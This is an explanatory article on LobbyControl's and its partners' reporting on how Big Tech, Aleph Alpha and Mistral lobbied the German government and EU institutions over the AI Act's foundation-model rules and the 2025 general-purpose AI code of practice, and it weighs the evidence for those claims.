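# LobbyControl's reporting on Big Tech and German lobbying over the EU AI Act

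## LobbyControl and the AI Act rules in dispute

LobbyControl is a German non-profit association that investigates how companies and interest groups influence politics in Berlin and Brussels, and campaigns for stricter lobbying rules. Between 2023 and 2025 it reported on the making of the AI Act (KI-Verordnung), the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. Its central claim was that technology companies, including the German start-up Aleph Alpha, used privileged access to governments to weaken the Act's rules for foundation models, the large AI models that developers can adapt to many applications. LobbyControl uses "privileged access" to mean more frequent, earlier or higher-level contact with decision-makers than other interests get.

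### A research group that campaigns

LobbyControl is a registered association (*eingetragener Verein*) that began in 2005 and has offices in Cologne and Berlin. According to its annual report, the *Jahresbericht 2025/2026*, it took in €2.24 million in 2025, about 84 percent of it from private individuals' donations and membership fees. Two institutional funders, the Schöpflin Stiftung and Olin gGmbH, gave €160,000 and €70,000 respectively. The association accepts no donations from companies, and no single donor may supply more than a tenth of its annual budget. Technology companies therefore don't fund its work on them, but it depends on supporters who presumably share its view of corporate lobbying.

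LobbyControl wants limits on the power of large technology companies, a cap on donations to political parties and more openness about who influences laws. It also campaigned for years for the German lobby register, the Bundestag's public list of those who lobby parliament and the federal government. The social scientist Dieter Plehwe recounts this campaign in *Mehr Transparenz wagen* and adds that many researchers have been active in the association. LobbyControl has itself been on the register since January 2022, and the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists it as a non-governmental organisation. According to its accounts, 58 percent of its 2025 spending went to "campaigns", a heading that covers research and publications as well as protest actions and guided tours of Berlin's lobbying district.

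LobbyControl worked on the AI Act with Corporate Europe Observatory, a research and campaign group in Brussels, and Observatoire des Multinationales, a French watchdog. In March 2024 the three published companion articles in German, English and French, which Corpwatchers' *Trojan horses* presents as joint research. They timed the release for the European Parliament's final vote. In a press release the day before, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) and its partners warned that corporate lobbying could weaken the rules further once authorities began to apply them.

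This double role affects how to read the results. The joint English article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) opens with the charge that start-ups and Big Tech "successfully captured the policy-making process". That charge is a campaigner's judgement, but outsiders can check the meetings, dates and lobby papers it is based on.

### What the evidence can show

LobbyControl and its partners rely on lobby registers, published lists of meetings, official documents that authorities release on request, and interviews.

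In *Lobbyreport 2024*, LobbyControl's review of German transparency rules, Eschmann and Lange (2024) used the agency FGS Global to show what the German lobbying register left out. The agency's entry listed 75 lobbyists, 33 clients and €2.21 million in lobbying expenses for 2022. It did not show which laws the agency had tried to influence, what it had done for each client or how the money was divided among them. A reform that the Bundestag passed in October 2023 requires lobbyists to give more detail about their aims, but it took effect only in March 2024, too late for the AI Act negotiations. The EU's Transparency Register has a different weakness, which is that lobbyists declare their own spending, and only in broad ranges. In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank suspected one Apple-funded trade group of declaring too little, because it reported €100,000 to €199,999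 for EU lobbying while its Belgian accounts showed total expenditure of €378,000. The gap is grounds for suspicion but not proof, because the two figures measure different things.

Lists of meetings give more direct evidence of contact with decision-makers. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, a Corporate Europe Observatory report, Schyns (2023) counted 1,012 meetings on AI that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56 percent of them. But only the MEPs who steer a law through the Parliament had to report their meetings, and some did so only after the researchers contacted them. Parliamentary assistants, who do much of the drafting, and the diplomats who negotiate for member states in the Council did not have to report theirs. The true number of meetings is therefore higher, and the industry share could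 be higher or lower than 56 percent.

Even a complete list of meetings would show access but not influence. Google had the most meetings, with 28, but the consumer organisation BEUC came second with 18, ahead of Microsoft, and it would be odd to conclude that BEUC had more influence on the law than Microsoft did. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that two-thirds of the 277 AI meetings MEPs had registered in 2023 by mid-October were with industry. Most of the 277 took place before the Parliament voted in June, yet the Parliament still voted for duties that Google, Microsoft and Meta spent the next months trying to cut back.

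Documents are stronger evidence because they record what a lobbyist asked for, when and in what words. Corporate Europe Observatory used a freedom of information request to obtain a Microsoft paper dated 13 October 2023. The paper urged member states to regulate "only the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a clear sign of inside knowledge. That may well be right, but Google had already asked in early September for rules limited to the most capable models, so the idea was circulating before any leak.

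A match between a lobby paper and a later government position is similarly ambiguous, because the government may have adopted the company's argument or already held the same view. The records officials release can also be incomplete. Silva, Vranken and Bank, writing for LobbyControl, Corporate Europe Observatory and the Dutch research centre SOMO, reported that many participants at EU workshops on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, had concealed ties to Big Tech. It then emerged that the European Commission had left most participants' affiliations out of the files it released, and Silva and colleagues published a correction stating that many of these people had declared their ties. Freedom of information requests do not cover MEPs' files at all.

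Interviews fill some of these gaps. Schyns spoke to about a dozen Brussels insiders and experts. One of them, a parliamentary assistant, explained that successful lobbyists find it more productive to meet assistants than MEPs, which no register would show. Anonymity leaves readers unable to judge a source's motives, so such statements carry most weight when public evidence supports them. In 2023, an unnamed source told Corporate Europe Observatory that Germany was increasingly backing French resistance to rules for foundation models. That claim is easy to believe because both governments openly took that position in the negotiations.

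### Regulating the use or the model

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Its draft sorted AI systems by use and banned a few uses, such as social scoring. Systems for recruitment, policing or education counted as high-risk, and their providers would have to put them through a conformity assessment before selling them. A chatbot's provider would mainly have to tell users they were dealing with a machine, and most other AI would face no new obligations.

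A model that can write job advertisements, summarise medical notes and draft computer code does not fit this scheme, because it has no single use. The Commission at first left out such general-purpose AI. Negotiators then debated for two years whether to regulate only the risky applications or also the models they are built on.

The case for regulating only applications rests on the argument, made by Microsoft in 2022, that a provider who does not know a tool's purpose cannot comply with requirements written for high-risk purposes. Google later compared rules for models to supervising the details of a car's production instead of crash-testing the car. Critics of regulating only applications pointed out that a flaw in a model passes into every product built on it. If the training data are biased, a small firm that turns the model into recruitment software inherits the bias without having seen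 the data, and under an applications-only law it would also bear the burden of compliance.

Microsoft's argument is strong against rules that depend on a system's purpose, but much weaker against duties that any developer could meet without knowing the purpose, such as documenting training data or testing for security flaws. Cost was also disputed. Cédric O, a former French minister who advised the start-up Mistral AI, wrote that the proposed rules would in practice prohibit European language models. A speaker at a briefing by the Science Media Center (2024) argued that compliance costs are a serious hurdle for small and medium-sized firms, but typically not for start-ups that develop advanced foundation models, because development is so expensive anyway.

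By early 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory had already documented how US companies lobbied on this question. Schyns used released papers to show that Google told the Commission that a French proposal for rules on general-purpose systems "completely shifts the burden" to their providers, and that Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency of the Council that the Act needed no section on such systems. The Software Alliance, a lobby group that Microsoft founded, organised a letter against the rules, and a European association of small firms reported that Big Tech had asked some of its members to sign it. In September 2022 the US government sent the Czech presidency a paper with similar objections. The Council's position of December 2022 then left the detailed rules for general-purpose AI to a later decision by the Commission. Schyns judged that the lobbying "certainly appears to have had the desired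 effect", but conceded that the Council's secrecy made it hard to establish how. She also expected the final negotiations to postpone strict duties for general-purpose AI, but that expectation was soon outdated.

### From the Parliament's draft to the final Act

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and in March 2023 the two MEPs in charge of the AI Act proposed to treat systems like it as high-risk. The Parliament settled on a milder, separate set of duties for foundation models. It adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Parliament, Council and Commission then began closed negotiations on a final text, known as the trilogue.

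By October the negotiators were discussing tiers, with the strictest rules for the most capable models. The talks stalled on 10 November when Germany, France and Italy refused tighter regulation of foundation models (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A compromise emerged in the final round in December. On 7 December, while the talks were still running, the law professor Philipp Hacker told a Science Media Center (2023) briefing that negotiators seemed to have found one on foundation models. The whole deal took 36 hours of negotiation. The Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models (the legal term that replaced "foundation models") began to apply in August 2025.

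Article 28b of the Parliament's position, later published in the EU's Official Journal (European Parliament, 2024), addressed every provider of a foundation model and added duties for generative models, which produce text, images or similar content. In the final Act, Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds duties for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also place other models in it.

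| Subject | Draft Article 28b: all foundation models | Final Act: all general-purpose models | Final Act: extra duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law | No general duty | Assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| Testing | Test performance, safety and cybersecurity, with independent experts | No general duty | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks; protect it against theft and intrusion |
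| Training data | Check data for suitability and bias; for generative models, publish a summary of copyrighted training data | Publish a summary of all training content; adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law | None |
| Documentation | Write technical documentation and instructions for firms that build on the model; register it in an EU database | Keep technical documentation for authorities; inform firms that build on the model | Notify the Commission; report serious incidents |
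| Energy | Measure consumption and reduce it | State known or estimated consumption in the documentation | None |

Providers of free and open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation duties but still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The draft's rule that users must be told when content is machine-generated moved to another article, which covers AI systems in general. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet their duties for models.

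Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in March 2024 that the negotiators had deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations, leaving only transparency rules for models below the threshold. This is mostly accurate for those models, with the required copyright policy as the main exception. The Parliament wanted developers of every foundation model to look for risks and reduce them. The Act requires this only above the threshold, where the duty still covers risks to fundamental rights. The group counted GPT-4 as the only model above the threshold at the time, but developers have since trained many more that exceed it.

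The companies did not get everything they asked for. Google and Microsoft both wanted the copyright disclosure removed, but the final version is broader than the draft, since the summary must cover all training content. Both also tried to confine the transparency rules to images, audio and video, but the Act covers text as well. They did better on outside scrutiny. Microsoft had asked negotiators to strike the references to independent experts, and Article 55 lets providers do the evaluation themselves. For most models, the Act requires less than the Parliament's draft but more than the Commission's 2021 proposal, which contained no duties for them.

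## Aleph Alpha and Berlin's position on foundation models, 2023 to March 2024

Aleph Alpha is a Heidelberg company that set out in 2019 to build large language models in Europe. Its co-founder Jonas Andrulis ran it during the AI Act negotiations. In March 2024 LobbyControl and its partners argued that Aleph Alpha had unusual access to the German government and had used it to weaken the rules for foundation models. Felix Duffy, a LobbyControl campaigner, said in a Corporate Europe Observatory press release (2024) that the government had "willingly opened its doors" to the company, which "led to a watering down of the rules". LobbyControl's *Jahresbericht 2023/24* (2024) makes the same charge in one sentence about AI start-ups in general.

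There is good evidence for the access, but weaker evidence that it changed the government's position. Files from the German economics ministry suggest that officials had their own reasons.

### Twelve meetings in six months

According to the joint article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries (the officials directly below a minister) between June and November 2023. It met Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economics minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing, among others. In August the government also invited Andrulis to its cabinet retreat at Meseberg, where he met all the ministers. These contacts coincided with the trilogue, which began in June and was in its last weeks by November. Aleph Alpha joined the German lobby register on 17 August (Lobbyregister, *Aleph Alpha GmbH*, 2023).

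LobbyControl also obtained Aleph Alpha's lobby papers, in which the company insisted that the law should regulate only the applications of AI models, not the models themselves. According to the article, the German government took up this point.

The article also reports that 78 percent of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with corporate interests. Corporate Europe Observatory's November 2023 report had counted 84 such meetings out of 97, or about 87 percent. The article doesn't explain the difference, though the earlier count could not have covered the whole year. Industry dominated the Commission's meetings on either count, but the article gives no comparable share for German ministers. It therefore shows that Aleph Alpha's access was frequent and high-level, but not how it compared with that of consumer groups, researchers or other companies.

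### What the economics ministry wanted in April 2023

Two months before the first of the 12 meetings, Habeck's Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action (BMWK) was already looking for companies to talk to. He had brought up large AI models on 21 February at a regular round table with companies from the DAX, Germany's main share index. On 30 March two of his state secretaries decided to hold a separate round table on these models as soon as possible.

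In a memo of 13 April, BMWK's *Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), officials proposed inviting senior executives from ten DAX companies and representatives of "relevant start-ups", naming Merantix Momentum, Lengoo and Aleph Alpha. The 45-minute meeting was to take place by video on 20 April. The officials also advised making the ministry's engagement visible because the media were reporting so widely on AI. The joint article quotes this advice as a sign of how anxious European politicians were about falling behind. In the memo, it is a plan to publicise the round table with a press release and social media posts straight afterwards, which would say little about the content to keep the discussion confidential.

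BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), the briefing that officials wrote for the meeting, warned that Germany could become dependent on American models. Since 2017, 73 percent of large AI models had come from the United States and 15 percent from China. Microsoft was investing $10 billion, while Aleph Alpha had raised €28 million in venture capital. The officials worried that German companies would have to share sensitive data with foreign providers and would find it hard to switch providers, and that people trained in Germany might leave. The talking points for the state secretaries included the fear that German firms would end up as mere users of products from large US corporations "who then set the rules".

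The officials hoped to persuade company boards to invest. They did not want to discuss public money unless someone else raised it, because they doubted the budget had any. They mentioned the AI Act only in passing, writing that without its own foundation models, Germany would have less control over the quality of such models, including with regard to the Act's requirements. They treated the law as one more reason to have German models and did not describe it as an obstacle to building them.

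Industry had helped shape this view of the problem. The 73 and 15 percent figures came from a feasibility study on large European AI models that the KI Bundesverband, the German AI industry association, had produced with funding from the ministry. The ministry then had the association give the opening talk at the round table. So the ministry was seeking out companies partly on the basis of an analysis from their own association.

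### Andrulis's objections to Article 28b

A month later, on 24 May 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on generative AI. The committee asked Andrulis what politicians should do to keep Germany from becoming completely dependent on foreign foundation models. The ministry's briefing had raised the same concern, with almost the same figures. In his written answer, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme von Jonas Andrulis*, Andrulis described Aleph Alpha as the only European provider of base models of comparable size. The ministry's officials had seen the AI Act as one more reason to have German models, but Andrulis saw it as an obstacle, arguing that regulation was making it harder for Europe to catch up.

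He also complained about the uncertainty created by the draft's many undefined legal terms, which he expected standards bodies, regulators and finally the European Court of Justice to take years to settle. He wrote that customers were already anticipating the rules in contract negotiations, which was raising costs before the law was passed.

His more specific objections concerned Article 28b, which contained the Parliament's proposed duties for foundation models. Andrulis quoted the requirement to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and asked how a small or medium-sized company could do this. He argued that it would need to have or buy expertise in constitutional law, environmental protection, health and safety, at a cost nobody could predict. He added that the duty would make it risky to use any open-source foundation model. He raised similar objections to the requirements for technical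 documentation, a summary of copyrighted training data and testing with independent experts. He wrote that copyright, data protection and climate protection were important but belonged in other laws.

He accepted some duties for developers. He argued that a business using generative AI for a high-risk purpose can only take responsibility for it if the provider is open about its methods and the business can understand and shape the environment in which the model runs. This suited Aleph Alpha, which marketed its models to companies and authorities that wanted to keep control of their data. His position was still more moderate than the one LobbyControl found in the company's lobby papers.

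The argument about cost has some force, because much of the work of documenting and testing a model does not shrink with the size of the company. But if Aleph Alpha was the only European provider of its kind, Article 28b would have burdened few small developers. Without the article, thousands of businesses and public agencies would bear the costs, as Jascha Bareis pointed out in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Aleph Alpha's own finances also changed quickly. By November 2023 it had announced investment of $500 million, though this was still far less than Microsoft was spending.

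Andrulis also wrote that it was no surprise that very well-funded corporations from outside Europe were calling for strong regulation. He argued that they could meet any demand for documentation with armies of lawyers and, if necessary, fight it in court, while start-ups could not. He may have been thinking of the companies' general public appeals for AI regulation. On Article 28b, however, Google and Microsoft lobbied against some of the same duties that he criticised, including the copyright disclosure, although large companies could afford to comply more easily than Aleph Alpha could. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but he later withdrew the threat.

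### From the October summit to the final vote

In October 2023, officials from Germany, France and Italy met technology industry representatives to discuss industrial cooperation on AI. Afterwards, Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI", and stressed that the AI Act should follow a risk-based approach. The joint article remarks that he sounded like a spokesperson for the tech industry. He also said that Europe's competitiveness depended on developing AI in Europe, as his officials had told companies in April.

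By then the Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council were proposing stricter rules for "high-impact" foundation models. Developers would have to let testers attack a model before its release to find weaknesses, and auditors would examine the model and its data afterwards. After blocking these rules on 10 November, the three governments wrote a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models instead.

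Bareis thought this was a contradiction. He wrote that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed their codes, and that nobody could punish them if they did not. He also attributed the paper to pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral but did not describe how that pressure had worked. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn that dropping foundation models from the law would be seen as "a historic failure".

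The deal of 8 December kept binding duties for foundation models, so the three governments did not get the self-regulation they had asked for. For most models, however, the duties were much lighter than the Parliament had wanted. Four days later, Aleph Alpha (2023) "moderately" welcomed the compromise. The company expected some late changes to prevent overregulation "in certain areas", but called the requirements for general-purpose models demanding and warned that unclear terms could hurt smaller providers. Andrulis later sounded more satisfied, saying that the current version was "fine" and that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line".

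When the Belgian presidency put the finished text to the member states in early 2024, Germany, France and Italy again complained that it over-regulated general-purpose models, as Dimi and Michele (2024) reported in a newsletter on EU policy. The three accepted the text once enough other governments had agreed. On 26 January the KI Bundesverband (2024), Germany's AI industry association, had said it was somewhat surprised by the debate over Germany's approval. The association disliked parts of the law, especially its definition of AI, but feared that a failure might do more damage, since the European elections could leave businesses in uncertainty for months. Lobbying by AI companies therefore does not easily explain the German government's resistance at this point.

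### Did the meetings change Berlin's position?

Several facts fit LobbyControl's account. Aleph Alpha asked the government in writing for a law that did not regulate models. Its chief executive met the chancellor and the responsible ministers during the negotiations, and in November Germany opposed binding rules for models in Brussels. Andrulis's remark about the finish line also suggests that he thought people had worked for the result, although he did not say who.

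However, this position did not originate with Aleph Alpha. The Commission's first draft had regulated only uses, and both Microsoft and OpenAI had argued for that approach before the 12 meetings began. The government also had its own reason to meet Aleph Alpha, because it wanted German foundation models and the April briefing in the ministry's files listed the company's Luminous model among the relatively successful ones. The joint article does not say who requested the 12 meetings or what the participants discussed at each. If ministers issued many of the invitations, the meetings are still evidence of privileged access, but weaker evidence of successful lobbying.

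Similar wording does not reliably show who influenced whom. According to the joint article, the German ministry responsible for carrying out the AI Act promised a low-bureaucracy, innovation-friendly solution in early 2024. More than two years later, in August 2026, Mistral declared in the German lobby register that it was lobbying for an implementation with exactly these two qualities (Lobbyregister, *Nationale Umsetzung AI Act*, 2026).

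The April files contain no position on Article 28b. In April the ministry wanted German models, and by November the government was resisting binding rules for models in general. The first position did not necessarily lead to the second, because a government that feared dependence on US companies could also have supported strict rules for the largest models, nearly all of which were American. Andrulis had argued in May that rules for foundation models would hold back European developers, and Aleph Alpha pressed the government to leave models unregulated. It is therefore plausible that the company supplied some of the reasoning for a policy whose goal the ministry had already chosen. Internal drafts or minutes from the summer of 2023 might show how much the company contributed.

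Neither the joint article nor the press release includes a reply from the government or Aleph Alpha. Habeck had publicly defended his policy in October by arguing that Europe needed to develop its own AI. Aleph Alpha wrote in its December statement that it had "always advocated a moderate regulatory approach". This fairly describes parts of Andrulis's statement to the Bundestag, but it is hard to reconcile with a demand for no regulation of models at all.

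### Mistral and the "Trojan horse" charge

The joint article goes beyond the claim about access in Berlin and argues that European start-ups did the large US companies' lobbying for them. Corpwatchers announced the research under the title *Trojan horses*. Most of the evidence for this argument concerns Mistral AI, the Paris start-up founded in April 2023.

Mistral had only 22 employees, but its representatives met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, little more than two months after its founding. Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, also attended a dinner with President Emmanuel Macron. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. There is no comparable testimony from Berlin, and Polu's remark doesn't establish that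 the announcement concerned the AI Act.

Mistral's main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's state secretary for digital affairs until 2022. In office he had said that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with different rules from the United States. After joining Mistral he helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness. According to the joint article, the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues and from owning shares in technology companies, and his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million. He also sat on a government advisory committee on generative AI with Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and representatives of Google and Meta.

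In February 2024, two months after the deal on the AI Act, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two companies had already been planning this during the negotiations. He reported that many people involved had noticed that Microsoft, Google and others lobbied less towards the end, because Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft, and the Commission said it would look at the partnership under competition law.

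Microsoft's deal with Mistral weakened the argument that lighter rules would make Europe less dependent on US companies. Euronews (2025) reported that Microsoft now had first access to Mistral's models through its cloud service. It also cited the Dutch research centre SOMO, which found that 10 of the 12 AI firms it studied relied on cloud services from Microsoft, Amazon or Google. But none of this shows that Mistral was acting for Microsoft in 2023. Mistral had raised €105 million within weeks of its founding, so an investment of €15 million was too small to give Microsoft control. Mistral also had its own interest in light rules.

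The charge fits Aleph Alpha less well. The company used Oracle's cloud services and Nvidia's chips, and Hewlett Packard became one of its investors, but most of its backers were European. Its interests overlapped with those of Google and Microsoft, which also wanted to exempt less capable models from the rules, but were not identical. According to the watchdogs, the Act's heaviest duties covered only OpenAI's GPT-4 when the law passed. The compromise gave the start-ups more relief than it gave the US companies they had supposedly lobbied for. Mensch called the Act "perfectly manageable" for Mistral.

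### Aleph Alpha after the AI Act

The case for sparing European developers assumed that they would keep developing foundation models. Aleph Alpha changed strategy in September 2024, nine months after the deal. In *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex that by July 2025 the company had moved from building "frontier" models to providing AI products for businesses, including by adapting other companies' models. It was preparing to sign two of the three chapters of the code of practice, but not the one on systemic risk.

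The funding gap the ministry described in its April briefing is a simpler explanation for this decision than the AI Act, and no version of Article 28b would have closed that gap. The Act's duties for general-purpose models can hardly have forced the decision, since they did not apply until August 2025, although customers and investors may have anticipated them, as Andrulis had said they did in 2023.

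Andrulis no longer runs the company. Europe Alternatives' *Aleph Alpha*, an online directory page, names Ilhan Scheer and Reto Spörri as its managing directors and dates the change of strategy to 5 September 2024. It also lists a merger with the Canadian AI company Cohere, dated 24 April 2026, which would value the two at a combined $20 billion and still needed regulatory approval. A directory entry is weak evidence for a deal of that size. Lobbyregister's *Aleph Alpha GmbH* (2026) shows that the company was still registered as a lobbyist under its own name on 31 July 2026, with headquarters in Heidelberg and an office in Berlin.

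## The code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act leaves most of the detail on how providers of the most capable models should assess and reduce systemic risks to a voluntary code of practice. The 2023 dispute over whether to regulate models at all therefore continued as a dispute over the code's wording. On 30 April 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory reported that large technology companies had better access to the drafting process and had successfully lobbied for a weaker text. The final version, published ten weeks later, supports part of their account, but the drafters had by then partly reversed one of the changes the two groups had criticised most.

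### How the experts wrote the code

The AI Office, a new unit within the Commission, ran the process. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 outside experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje Schaake, to lead four working groups. One group dealt with transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three dealt with risk assessment, technical safeguards and company governance, but only for models with systemic risk.

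The experts wrote the text, and participants commented on it in surveys and meetings. There were about 1,000 participants, according to Cynthia Kroet's Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reports 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The experts also met MEPs and representatives of the member states, and held separate workshops for model providers. The Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 passed without a final text, as the European Parliament's research service noted (EPRS, 2025).

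### Workshops for some, emojis for others

The two groups' investigation, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, relies on interviews with insiders and on lobby papers, some confidential. None of the people it quotes by name works for a model provider, so the report shows the companies' views only through their lobbying.

The provider workshops are central to its argument. The invitation list reportedly included 15 US companies, nearly half of the total, among them Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, as well as Mistral. About 350 other organisations had no access to these workshops and attended working group meetings and crowded plenaries instead. There, they had to submit questions beforehand through the online tool Slido. Participants voted on each other's questions, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. During the meetings, participants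 could not unmute themselves or write comments, only react with emojis.

Sources also told the investigators that participants never received the promised minutes of the provider workshops. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers Council asked for a list of participants but did not get one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and later looked them up to find allies. Civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19 said participants learned there that only minor changes were still possible.

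The Commission rejected the charge. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet that nobody had received any "structural favouring" and that everyone had been able to take part "through the same channels". This is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which lists provider workshops as a feature of the process. In January 2025, Google had made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. This was true by headcount, but a company in a workshop with about thirty others can say far more than an organisation competing with hundreds for one of ten questions.

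Providers know how they build and test their models, and the code depends on their signatures, so there are good reasons to consult them separately. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Neither point explains why the other participants never saw the minutes.

The imbalance may have grown after April. In an opinion article of 30 June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote that a few leading US companies were getting bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics but will* (2025), some observers praised the process as inclusive, although they thought its pace and technical demands kept people out.

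### The complaint about the consultants

The Commission had also hired the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, to help the AI Office. The investigation found that all three had ties to companies the code would cover. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help introduce its AI assistant Copilot in French companies, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which described itself as "a key partner" to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, among others. CEPS's corporate members, who pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

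In early June 2025, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules, according to *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025). The Commission's tender had excluded bidders with conflicting interests that might affect their work. The complainants could also cite a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned against giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the relevant market.

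How serious the conflict was depends on what the consultants did. Insiders said they mostly did organisational work, such as communications and preparing meetings, but also reviewed or summarised written comments that went into the drafting. Handling the comments is the most sensitive task, because whoever condenses hundreds of submissions can affect which points the drafters notice. The investigation offers no evidence that anyone slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. He thought they could still be politically problematic, and wanted to know whether the firms had declared them and whether the Commission had checked.

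The Commission did not reply to the investigators before publication. By early June it had not answered their follow-up questions either, according to the two groups' account in Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Ombudswoman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint. In 2026 she named three ongoing inquiries related to AI, none of them about the consultants. They concern technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the Act and the code, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*.

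### "Scope creep": the industry's objections

The companies' main objection was that the drafts required more than the law did. Google raised this in Berlin as well as Brussels. Google Germany's entry in the country's lobby register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung im AI* (2025), lists six papers on the code, one of them 102 pages long. The company sent them to the economics, digital and finance ministries and to members of the Bundestag between October 2024 and February 2025.

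Bundestag members received a one-page paper from Google, *AI Act Code of Practice*, dated 17 February 2025 in the register. In it Google called for a fundamental revision of the code and warned of "scope creep", meaning measures with no legal basis in the Act. It objected to mandatory external risk assessments at every stage of development, and argued that publishing details about training data, computing power and energy use could expose trade secrets and create security risks.

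The German internet industry association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, made the legal argument more precisely. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco pointed out that recital 114 of the Act mentions testing by external experts only as an option. It argued that a code making such testing compulsory would therefore upset a balance that only legislators should change. eco is right about the recital, but one could answer that the code is voluntary and that a company can comply with the Act in some other way. Companies are less free to refuse the code, however, if signatories can expect easier treatment from the regulator.

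The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, also lobbied Berlin on this point. It asked for a code that requires testing by qualified, independent third parties in its register entry *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle* (2025).

The US government also applied pressure. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that EU regulation could "kill" AI. At the end of April, Bloomberg reported that the US Mission to the EU had written to the Commission, calling the code excessively burdensome and pushing for a pause in implementing the AI Act. The Commission confirmed that it had received a letter. Since the third draft came out in March, the letter is unlikely to have caused the changes that LobbyControl and its partner criticised in that draft.

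### Discrimination on the risk list

The investigation's best-documented example is the list of risks that providers must assess. The second draft required providers to assess "systemic risks" but made a category of additional risks optional. In papers for the member states, Google and Microsoft both argued that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" belonged in the optional category. They used identical wording, which the investigators took as proof that the two competitors had coordinated. A trade association could also have supplied the text, which would be another form of coordination.

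The third draft moved discrimination to the optional category. The experts wrote that feedback had led to substantial changes, but they did not say whose feedback had led to this one. This is stronger evidence of influence than anything available for Aleph Alpha in 2023, because the experts made one specific change already requested in the papers. They may still have had their own reasons for making it.

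Under the third draft, providers had to check for such risks only if these were reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model. Van der Geest objected that providers would decide for themselves what was foreseeable. Yet both conditions come from the Act, which defines systemic risk in almost the same words in Article 3(65). That definition already made it difficult to treat discrimination as a systemic risk, because a model does not need to be especially capable to discriminate against job applicants. But the same article expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, so the companies could not plausibly claim that the subject lay entirely outside the law.

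MEPs who had negotiated the Act protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. According to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI*, they were alarmed that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

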